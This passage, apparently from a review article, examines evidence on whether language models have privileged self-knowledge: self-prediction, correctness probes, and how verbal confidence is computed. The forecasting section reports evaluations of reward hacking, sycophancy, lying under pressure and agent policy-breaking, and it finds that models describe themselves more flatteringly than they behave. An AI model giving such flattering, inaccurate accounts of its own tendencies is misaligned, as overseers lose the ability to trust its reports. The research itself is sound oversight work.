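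A's judgements tracked A's own probabilities no better, to a statistically detectable degree, than those of its seed twins, its base or instruction-tuned counterpart, or other members of its family. Only unrelated models did worse, by 0.03. The researchers then ran a regression that held similarity constant, measuring it by how closely two models' string probabilities correlate:

r(ΔMeta of A, ΔDirect of B) = a + 0.10 × r(ΔDirect of A, ΔDirect of B) + c

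Here c depends on how A and B are related and is zero when they are the same model. If models have privileged access, c should be negative for all other pairs, because one model should predict another less well than their similarity alone would suggest. The estimated c was +0.05 both for models in the same family and for unrelated models, and was indistinguishable from zero for twins and for base and instruction-tuned pairs. By this equation, a model's judgements track its own probabilities no better than they track those of an unrelated model whose probabilities correlate with its own at 0.5.

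A second experiment tested the choice between two possible next words instead of grammar, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences. The last two have no right answer, so on these a model can't match its own probabilities just by being correct. The pattern was the same, including among the largest models alone.

### How far the null result reaches

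Robert Pasternak, a linguist, objects that Song and colleagues draw their conclusion from null results, and they acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently. The positive values of c are no stronger evidence than a null result. A model paired with itself always has a similarity of 1, and Song and colleagues report that the link between similarity and tracking came mostly from very dissimilar pairs. If the relationship flattens among similar models, a straight line will overshoot at 1 and make self-pairs look worse than they are.

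The comparison with near-twins has its own weakness, because it could easily have missed a modest advantage in self-prediction. Only the OLMo models, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, were available in several seeds. The twins' string probabilities were so similar that the analysis couldn't distinguish a model's match with its twin from its match with itself. That leaves very little information unique to one twin that could help it predict itself. The correlations were also below 0.25 to begin with, which made a small difference harder to detect.

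Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, also gives reason to doubt that string probabilities accurately reflect what a model knows. He tested 17 models on 282 sentence pairs that differ only in emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. When he showed Google's Gemma 4 31B both sentences, it chose the right one up to 95.3% of the time, far more often than its string probabilities favoured it. He suggests that models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted, which distorts the probabilities of both sentences. When he replaced the capitals with random symbols, accuracy by string probability fell further than accuracy by direct choice, as we would expect if he is right.

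He suggests that judgements test something like comprehension while probabilities test production. On this view, the judgements can still be evidence of what models know about language, but they don't support the case for introspection. If the two draw on different knowledge, a model that judges a sentence well is not reporting its own probabilities.

### Does similarity explain the 17 points?

Song and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues also found almost nothing before fine-tuning, when only GPT-4o was slightly above the baseline. The two studies disagree less about the data than about what the 30,000 fine-tuning examples brought out.

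Similarity can explain most of the advantage models have in predicting themselves. The other models in Binder's experiment, such as GPT-4o and Llama, were not closely similar to the models they predicted. GPT-4o could learn the general patterns in Llama's answers from examples and still follow its own habits on new prompts, which would produce the plateau at 35.2%. The test with changed behaviour rules out memorised facts but not similarity, because a model whose habits have changed is still more like its present self than its past one. Similarity can also explain the result for the spread of answers, since a model with Llama's habits would also have Llama's second and third choices.

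Even so, having the right habits isn't enough to answer the question. The forecaster has to get from a prompt embedded in a hypothetical question to "Fuji", and then to "u", without writing "Fuji" down. To do so, it uses the computation that would have produced the answer. An exact copy of Llama would forecast Llama as well as Llama does, but this wouldn't mean that Llama lacks access to its own answers. So the claim that a model simulates itself and the claim that it resembles itself are closer than they first appear. They differ only when a model has to track what distinguishes it from a nearly identical model.

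The sycophancy result is some evidence against resemblance as the full explanation. If Llama's habits helped it predict its own behaviour in general, it should also have predicted its own sycophancy better than other models did, unless models give in to pushback in much the same way. Llama had an advantage when it could compute a short answer in a single pass, but not when predicting how it would respond to a follow-up question, which is roughly the pattern we would expect from self-simulation.

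Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and he attributes this to each model's privileged access to the abstractions it has learned. He doesn't think these studies show that a model is aware of its own processing. The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim than his. Given the similarity objection, we can't infer a special faculty for self-observation from Llama beating GPT-4o. The objection doesn't undermine the more modest finding that a model trained on itself forecasts its own short answers better than a different model trained on the same facts. Repeating Binder's experiment with a seed twin as the outsider would show whether this advantage reflects anything more than similarity.

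### Untrained models from 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuning is a lot of trouble to go to before asking a model a question, and newer studies have looked for the advantage without it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report finding it in models that include GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their benchmark, IntrospectBench, has four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its own answer, such as the second or third, without giving the answer.
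- It reads an ethical dilemma and predicts how likely it would be to choose each option after reasoning step by step.
- It sees one of its own responses and picks which of several paraphrased prompts produced it.
- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

Across the benchmark, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). Scores on the word task ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. All the models scored above 90% on the clue task, so it hardly separated them.

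Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity between models, and their choice of tasks makes this more of a problem. They chose open-ended questions that models answer differently, so that no model could succeed by knowing the standard answer. But the more models differ, the worse another model will predict the target's answers simply because it is unlike the target. The word task also includes predicting the first word of the answer, which a model can get right by starting to answer the question. Binder's questions about properties were meant to block this shortcut.

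The ethical dilemmas are more interesting because the behaviour being forecast is long. The researchers compared three distributions over the two options: the one the model reached after reasoning, its forecast of that distribution, and its immediate answer without reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the forecast was much closer to the reasoned distribution than the immediate answer was. They take this as proof that the model has latent access to its long-term behaviour, but their analysis of Qwen3-32B's internals suggests a simpler explanation. In one late layer, the request for a forecast made the model spread its attention over more of the prompt, and copying this pattern into the immediate-answer run reproduced 23.9% of the shift in the model's choice. They conjecture that the wider attention gives a more careful reading of the dilemma. A more careful reading would bring any answer closer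 to the reasoned one, even if the model had no self-knowledge.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage with a different method. One model explained its behaviour, and a second model used the explanation to predict what the first would do. The second model also made predictions from explanations written by outside models, which saw only the first model's inputs and outputs. The first model's own explanations helped more, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from the private reasoning that many recent models write before they answer, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't produce such reasoning. However, the outside models came from different model families, so this study also lacked a near-twin for comparison.

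### Forecasting tendencies

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model usually wants to know its tendencies, such as how often it will give in to pressure or break a rule, and a single word of output is little evidence of those. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' predictions of such tendencies on nine behavioural evaluations, including bias, sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure and misbehaviour by agents. They used 12 model configurations from six labs, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning.

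Each evaluation measures how often a model behaves a certain way under different conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model forecasts its rate for each condition and is scored on the correlation between the forecast and measured rates, so it scores well if it can predict which subjects it gives in on most. Blandfort and Pawar then asked the models to make the same forecasts for "capable AI agents in general", and compared each model's forecasts with the other models' forecasts about themselves.

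| Information given | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | Average of what other models said about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The model's own forecasts came last in both rows. The last column has an unfair advantage because averaging many answers cancels some of their noise. A fairer test is whether each model's forecasts from the exact questions fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. The fit was +0.27 for its own behaviour and +0.25 for that of other models. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which uses no information from the model being predicted, reached +0.53.

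Models still had no advantage in predicting themselves when shown their own record on other conditions. They scored +0.19 at forecasting their remaining rates, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, scored +0.28.

These numbers would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing distinctive to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation is specific to each model. They divided the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average by the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, squared the result and subtracted it from 1. If the other models' average reaches 0.9 of that ceiling, 19% of the variation is specific to the model and could be explained by self-knowledge. This share was only about 4% for how hard a model finds different academic subjects,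 and up to about 97% in evaluations of whether an agent breaks the policy it was given.

Self-knowledge therefore had the most room to help on the agent evaluations. Models' forecasts about themselves beat their forecasts about agents in general on both evaluations (+0.11 against −0.09, and +0.22 against +0.02), but the other models' self-descriptions did about as well or better (+0.24 and +0.21). Models saw only the opening state of each agent task, so weak forecasts may partly reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction. The evidence for a signal specific to each model is a little better elsewhere. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' average already explained, self-forecasts from the exact questions still added +0.12, mostly on demographic bias and sycophancy. They caution that this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

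The one reliable effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description forecast rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for agents in general. Frontier models were not clearly better than smaller ones at describing themselves (+0.02), but the uncertainty is wide enough that a real gain is possible.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, as Binder's team had done. The training changed the behaviour it described, so the models partly learned to describe their earlier behaviour. Training on single prompts improved forecasts about single prompts but not about tendencies across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar think this is because the answer to one prompt exists inside the network while it processes that prompt, so fine-tuning can connect the answer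 to a report. A rate across many situations isn't represented in any single pass, so they think the model can only learn it as a fact about itself. If they are right, their negative result is compatible with Binder's positive one, and confidence in a particular answer is closer to what Binder tested.

### A shared cause inside the network

These comparisons between forecasters don't show how a model's report came about. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked instead for a common cause of what a model does and what it says it does. They gave fictional characters random preferences, setting how much Gregor Samsa, for example, cares about five attributes of a washing machine, such as noise and price. They trained Qwen3 models to choose between two products on a character's behalf, using data that never stated these preferences. In a separate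 context, they then asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't infer them from common sense or a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to make the choices, but only the largest showed signs of describing the preferences correctly. A tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter model, which was not trained to describe its preferences, learned to do so much later than it learned to make the choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its descriptions correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

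The newer version depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network than the older version did. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the network that put it into words to use it. To test this, they varied how many layers they trained in a 14-billion-parameter model. The model couldn't describe its preferences when they trained all 40 layers, but its descriptions were markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

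They then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new character with the same data. One model in each pair started from the 1,000-step version and described its preferences badly, while the other started from the 3,000-step version and described them well. Both made good choices. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the descriptions, then measured the overlap, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated ones. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the models that described themselves well and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, descriptions also relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49.

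To check that the overlap was causal, the researchers switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's performance on the other task recovered. Accurate models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many weight matrices to recover the same share. This is good evidence that their choices and descriptions had a common source. The method also doesn't require anyone to read the descriptions or know whether they are true.

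The researchers acknowledge that the two groups' scores overlap too much to classify an individual model. They consider a high score good evidence that a model reports accurately, but a low score only weak evidence that it doesn't, since a model might describe itself correctly in some other way. All 32 accurate models also came from one starting version and all 32 inaccurate ones from another, so anything else that changed between 1,000 and 3,000 steps could have contributed to the difference.

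The accurate model's report depends on the same stored preference as its behaviour, which the forecasting contests could not have shown. But the model has no advantage over an outsider who can observe its choices. The researchers estimated each character's preferences by fitting a simple regression to 16 of the model's choices, fewer than the 24 reports averaged to produce the model's own description.

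## Do models know when they are right better than other models do?

Binder and colleagues found that Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o did, but predicting correctness is a harder test because correctness also depends on the world. Suppose Llama dates a minor medieval battle to 1346, and a second model knows that it took place in 1364. The second model can tell that Llama is wrong without knowing anything about Llama. A model that knows more history can therefore judge Llama's correctness better than Llama can, even if Llama has information about itself that no other model has.

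An outsider who doesn't know the date can use Llama's record instead. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) compares this to listening to a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. A listener who speaks only English can recognise a language by its sound, look up Alice's error rate for it in a spreadsheet, and guess how likely she is to make a mistake.

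To find out how much of a trained confidence estimate comes from the question alone, researchers fine-tuned models to predict whether answers were right. They then repeated the training with the answers replaced by incorrect ones, but kept the labels that recorded whether the original answers had been right, so only the question's content could help predict the label. The models trained this way did about as well as a probe on unmodified activations, but clearly worse than models trained on the original answers. The question's content therefore accounts for much of the estimate but not all of it.

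Kapoor and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly finds that, after controlling for cues in the question, a model's own awareness contributes much less to predicting hallucinations (confident false statements) than earlier studies had reported.

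### Two large models judge each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-72B with Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and the same vector size, so fine-tuning should affect them in much the same way. Both models wrote free-text answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, and another model with access to the correct answers graded the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 graded examples to predict either its own correctness or the other model's. They used the probability of the reply "yes" as the prediction and tested it on about 3,500 questions. The predictor saw either the question and the response or only the question.

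| Predictor | Model being predicted | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

When both models could see Llama's response, Qwen was much better than Llama at telling whether it was right. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. A predictor that knows the answer can grade the response without any insight into the model that wrote it.

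Without the response, the predictor has no answer to grade and must estimate whether the model will succeed. If Llama had a private sense of what it knows, it should predict its own success better than Qwen does. Llama showed no such advantage, with an AUROC of 0.747 compared with Qwen's 0.753.

The question-only accuracies are less informative than they look, because always replying "yes" would score about 83.5% for Qwen and 78.3% for Llama. Qwen's AUROC for predicting when Qwen was right was 0.031 higher than Llama's. But Qwen was also slightly better than Llama at predicting when Llama was right, so part of that lead may be general skill. Comparing the average of the two self-predictions with the average of the two cross-predictions cancels any general difference between the predictors. On that comparison, self-prediction was better by about 0.013 when the predictor saw only the question,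 and worse by about 0.017 when it saw the response. With this many questions, a single AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so neither difference means much.

The question-only test also has a weakness, because the predictor can't see when a model starts to go wrong partway through a calculation. Responses averaged 198 tokens, and some to maths questions ran past 1,000. Giving the predictor the response supplies the missing evidence, but it also lets the stronger model judge whether the answer is correct.

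Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction in five model families, with or without fine-tuning. In a comparison of five smaller models without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every target model. It predicted Mistral 7B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral predicted its own. Among fine-tuned models that saw the response, Gemma 3 27B judged whether Gemma 3 4B was right with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 68.7% when Gemma 3 4B judged itself.

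If models have little private knowledge of whether they are right, one predictor should be able to predict correctness for many models. Xiao and colleagues trained such a "generalized correctness model" by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835), though it also had more examples to learn from. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, whose record it had never seen, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.876 against 0.853). In a version that saw only the question and the chosen letter, removing the answering model's name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The generalized model was using knowledge of the subject and of what language models find hard, and its predictions depended little on which model it was judging.

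### How agreement hides an advantage

A model may have private knowledge about whether it is right even if another model predicts this equally well. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this overlap can hide a model's advantage in judging its own answers.

Suppose a model and a peer are both right on 62 of 100 questions and both wrong on 23, while the model alone is right on 8 and the peer alone on 7. The model gets 70 right in total, and its result matches the peer's on 85. If a predictor has the peer's results but no information about the model, and it assumes that the two results always match, then on 85 questions it will correctly predict whether the model is right.

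The predictor's AUROC is also high. The model's 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The predictor ranks 62 × 23 = 1,426 pairs correctly and 8 × 7 = 56 the wrong way round, and ties on the other 618. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.83, which is higher than any question-only score in the table above, even though the predictor has no information about the model.

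Private knowledge can therefore help only on the other 15 questions. Suppose probes on the model's own activations and on the peer's are each correct on 64 of the 85 shared questions. On the remaining 15, the model's own probe is correct on 9 and the peer's on 7, or 60% against 47%. Over all 100 questions, the scores are 73 and 71. On a test of 1,000 questions, the sampling error in either score is about 1.4 points, so a sizeable advantage on the questions where private knowledge can help would be easy to miss in the overall scores.

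Ashuach and colleagues found that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. If two models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on only 58%.

As models improve, there is probably even less room for one to predict its own correctness better than another model can. Two models that are each right on 95% of questions must both be right on at least 90%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors grow more similar as capability rises, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by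 chance. More accurate pairs did so more often, even after adjusting for whether the models came from the same company.

Shared mistakes also limit how well another model can judge a response it can see, because a model with the same false belief will approve the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model to grade others. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself.

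### Questions on which the models disagree

One way to avoid the confound is to use only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models. On trivia, each model gave a higher P(IK) to questions it alone answered correctly, but training the models on each other's records gave mixed results.

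Ashuach and colleagues made this comparison using probes on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything, and trained linear classifiers to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. A self-probe made this prediction from that model's own activations, and a peer probe made it from another model's activations on the same question. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested maths (MATH and GSM1K).

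On the full test sets, Llama's and Qwen's self-probes did no better than the best peer probe. Gemma's self-probe beat the best peer probe by about 0.02 AUROC on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of whether the other models were right, which suggests that Gemma represents the questions better in general.

The researchers then scored the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a peer probe could then have learned to predict when the peer was right and reverse that prediction. The table gives the self-probe's lead over the best peer probe, averaged over layers, from a version of the experiment that also included Qwen-3-32B. An asterisk marks a statistically significant lead.

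| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

The advantage on factual questions is fairly consistent but small. Ashuach and colleagues report that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the peer probe's score and a perfect 1.0. Gemma's lead of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that gap, so the peer probe must have scored about 0.50, which is chance, and the self-probe about 0.53. At the best layer the lead was 0.081, which by the same arithmetic puts the self-probe at about 0.56.

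Selecting these questions also puts the peer at a disadvantage. The peer succeeds exactly where the other model fails, so any sign of the peer's success in its activations now indicates that the other model will fail. The lead is still evidence that activations hold information specific to one model, but it overstates the benefit on an ordinary set of questions, where nobody knows in advance which ones only one model will get right.

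The self-probe had no advantage in the early layers. Its advantage appeared at about layer 10 to 15 and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the private signal comes from retrieving stored facts. Much of the signal the probes use on factual questions, private or not, seems to be recognition of names. The researchers replaced each question with a sentence that only listed its names and nouns, then trained new probes on the resulting activations. These probes kept 54% of the original probes' above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Models trained on different text will recognise different minor actors and battles, so familiarity with names could plausibly supply some of the private signal too, though the experiment didn't test this.

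In maths the self-probes had no advantage at any consistent depth. On GSM1K the peer probes were mostly better, although each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 questions. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a maths problem lies in its structure, which any competent model can represent. Timing may also matter. The probes read activations before the model started its answer, which could run to 2,048 tokens in maths but only 32 for factual questions, so any mistake in the working came later. The result is evidence against private knowledge of whether a maths attempt will succeed, but it is little evidence on whether a model can tell that a finished attempt went wrong.

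### Correct, or only believed to be correct?

The self-probe's lead on factual questions may not come from detecting correctness. Models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones when asked, so a probe trained to detect right answers might learn to detect the ones the model believes. To separate the two, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) compares right answers that the model rejects with wrong answers that it endorses.

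Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were maths problems or asked which actor played a character in a film. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer. Lu kept only pairs where the model gave at least 70% probability to "yes" or to "no" for both answers. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before Lu asked the model for its opinion.

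A simple model of the activations shows what to expect. Let *o* be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let *s* be +1 if the model endorses the answer and −1 if it rejects it. Suppose correctness shifts the activations by *a* along a direction **u**, and the model's judgement shifts them by *b* along a direction **w**, both of length 1:

x = a·o·**u** + b·s·**w** + other variation

The usual way to find a "correctness" direction is to subtract the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. If the model endorses all its right answers and rejects all its wrong ones, this gives 2a**u** + 2b**w**, which mixes correctness with the model's judgement. Along this direction, the average score of wrong answers the model endorses minus that of right answers it rejects is 4(b² − a²). The errors therefore score higher on average whenever judgement affects the activations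 more than correctness does (b > a).

Lu fitted a direction using only correctness labels, on either maths or films, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. A direction that tracked correctness would have scored below 0.5.

Lu then estimated one direction for judgement and another for correctness, each calculated to cancel out the other factor. The judgement direction predicted the model's judgements in the other subject, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. Even within a single subject, it beat chance only for Llama on maths. The difference between the two directions remained after controls for the length and probability of the response.

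These are unusual cases, and Lu doesn't claim that they show how often ordinary answers conflict with the model's judgement. They come from questions to which a model gives both right and wrong answers, which it then judges confidently but often badly. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 1,853 of its 2,780 right answers about films, and Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 1,719 of its 2,307 wrong answers in maths. The method uses simple differences between averages, so a more flexible probe trained for one subject might still find a signal of correctness. Lu still concludes that a probe can predict correctness well on average without this showing what the probe is detecting.

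It also affects how to interpret the self-probe's lead on factual questions. A model's tendency to trust its answers about familiar names would be private to that model, and would usually but not always accompany correct answers. Ashuach's probes read activations before the answer and Lu's read them after, so the two studies don't measure quite the same signal. Scoring self-probes and peer probes separately on the errors a model endorses would show whether any of the private signal concerns correctness itself.

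### How much private knowledge is left

The best evidence that models have private knowledge of their own correctness is that they predict it better than other models do, by about 0.015 to 0.035 AUROC. This lead appears in factual recall, on the roughly one-fifth of questions on which comparable models disagree. It mostly disappears on ordinary sets of questions, and none of these studies found it in maths before the model starts working on the problem. Even the factual lead may reflect which answers a model is inclined to believe.

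A stronger model that sees a small model's answer will usually judge it better than the small model itself. A developer with the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use and can only compare the model with its peers. None of these experiments tested a model above 72 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much a frontier model's own activations would add to a peer's judgment.

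## How does a model produce a confidence rating?

Comparing a model with outside judges shows how useful its self-assessment is, but not how it produces a confidence rating. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced the rating's origin by intervening on the activations of three models, mainly Gemma 3 27B.

Researchers have tested two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. Suppose someone asks a model what a hare's nest is called, it answers "form", and it then has to rate its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, by looking back over the question and the answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer as it produces it, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves that result when asked for a rating. If this second hypothesis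 is right, every answer comes with a signal that a developer could monitor without asking for a rating.

Gemma answered TriviaQA questions without writing out any reasoning. In a separate pass, it received the question, its own answer, a newline and a list of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:". The two most important tokens are the newline straight after the answer and the final colon, where the network predicts the first word of the rating. A transformer computes the activations at each token only from the text up to that token. At the newline, the network has processed the question and answer but no request for a rating, so any confidence signal there must have formed without one.

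The ratings were moderately informative. Gemma got 77.4% of the questions right, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

Kumaran and colleagues say that the newline's activations are the same as if the model had just written the answer. That is true only if the preceding text is identical in both passes, but it differed because the prompt in the answering pass began with the rating instructions. The experiments therefore show what happens when Gemma reads a finished answer of its own. It is reasonable to guess that the same thing happens as it writes one.

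### From the answer to the rating

The researchers first steered the model with a direction built in the usual way from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence correct answers. They added the direction, or its reverse, at one token and one layer at a time. Steering at the newline raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, which suggests that the newline holds a confidence signal. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, at an earlier colon in the instructions, or at the first token of the answer.

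Steering pushes the network artificially, so the next experiment, activation patching, used the network's own activations. The researchers replaced the answer tokens with averages from 100 other trials, which removed the information about which answer was being rated. On 200 trials where Gemma had given a high confidence rating, the rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered nothing (−1.4%). If a rating had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would bring it back to about 0.24. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered almost everything, which was inevitable because the last layer computes the rating directly from that token's activations.

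The newline holds information that can partly restore a rating when the answer is missing. The researchers say the recovery was only partial because a single repair leaves the activations corrupted everywhere else, and because other mechanisms may also contribute to the rating.

Information that can restore a disrupted rating might not be needed when the model runs normally. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues left the answers intact and replaced the activations at one token with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes anything specific to the question. Doing this at the newline disrupted the ratings, mostly around layer 25, and doing it at the final colon disrupted them from about layer 30. The token after the newline again made no difference. The disruption from the newline was also partial, so the model can often reach the same rating without the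 newline's question-specific information.

These results could also be explained if the newline stores only a summary of the answer and later layers work out the confidence from it. To test this, the researchers moved newline activations between trials matched on question and answer length. They used swaps between trials with similar ratings to measure the disruption that any foreign activations cause. Beyond that disruption, moving a newline from an unconfident trial into a confident one lowered the ratings, and the reverse swap raised them, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The effect peaked at layer 26.

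The swap shows that the newline carries a signal that sets the rating, not just the content of the answer. It doesn't show what the signal is based on, since a signal that only detected an unfamiliar name would give the same result.

In the last experiment, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens by setting the weights to zero, then counted how often the first token of the rating changed. As a control, they blocked attention between the final colon and the token after the newline, which changed about 10% of ratings.

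| Prompt | Route cut | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten phrases | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Ten phrases | Final colon reading the newline | no effect |
| Ten phrases | All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| Ten phrases | All later tokens reading the last answer token | 50%, or 20% if the newline could still read it |
| Ten phrases | All later tokens reading any of the answer | 70%, or 40% if the newline could still read it |
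| One digit | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| One digit | Final colon reading the newline | about 21%, at layers 30 to 36 |
| One digit | Newline reading the answer | about 20%, at layers 22 to 28 |

With the ten-phrase prompt, blocking the direct path from the newline to the final colon had no effect. This is only weak evidence against cached retrieval, because the signal could travel through the more than a hundred tokens of instructions between them. The researchers therefore tried a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and found that the signal took the direct path. Information moves from the answer to the newline at layers 22 to 28 and on to the final colon from about layer 30, and the last layer turns it into a rating.

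Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model does not compute its confidence just in time. The evidence is good for the final colon, since cutting it off from the question and answer had no more effect than the control. It is weaker for the instruction tokens between the answer and the colon, which can also attend to the answer and contain the request for a rating. When only the newline could still attend to the answer, 40% of ratings changed, which suggests that a lot of information normally reaches the rating by other routes. The researchers call cached retrieval the dominant mechanism but not the only one. Their experiments show that it exists in Gemma, but it is harder to say how dominant it is when patching gave a 24% recovery and the changes were about 20%, against 10% for the control.

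### Qwen and Magistral

Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, showed the same pattern. Steering, patching, averaging and swapping all had effects at the newline, and the effects at the final colon came in later layers. Steering changed Qwen's ratings less than Gemma's. Qwen's ratings also covered a narrower range, so the experiments used trials it had rated "Unlikely" as "low" and those it had rated "Likely" as "high".

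The results were more mixed for Mistral AI's Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". Restoring the newline after corruption recovered much of the confidence, and swapping newlines shifted the ratings, mainly upward. But averaging out the newline had no more effect than averaging out the token after it. Probes found information about the rating throughout the reasoning, with about as much at the last reasoning token as at the newline. The researchers suggest that the model can retrieve this information directly from the reasoning at the final colon.

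If so, Magistral stores a confidence signal at the newline but doesn't need it. Anyone could read the reasoning text, so a rating based on it would not depend on anything hidden inside the network.

### More than the probability of the answer

Even if a model stores its confidence at the newline, that confidence could be just the probability of its answer. Neuroscientists who study decisions distinguish two accounts of confidence. Under a first-order account, the signal that produces a decision also supplies the confidence in it. For a language model, this signal would be the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Under a second-order account, a partly separate computation evaluates the decision after the system commits to it.

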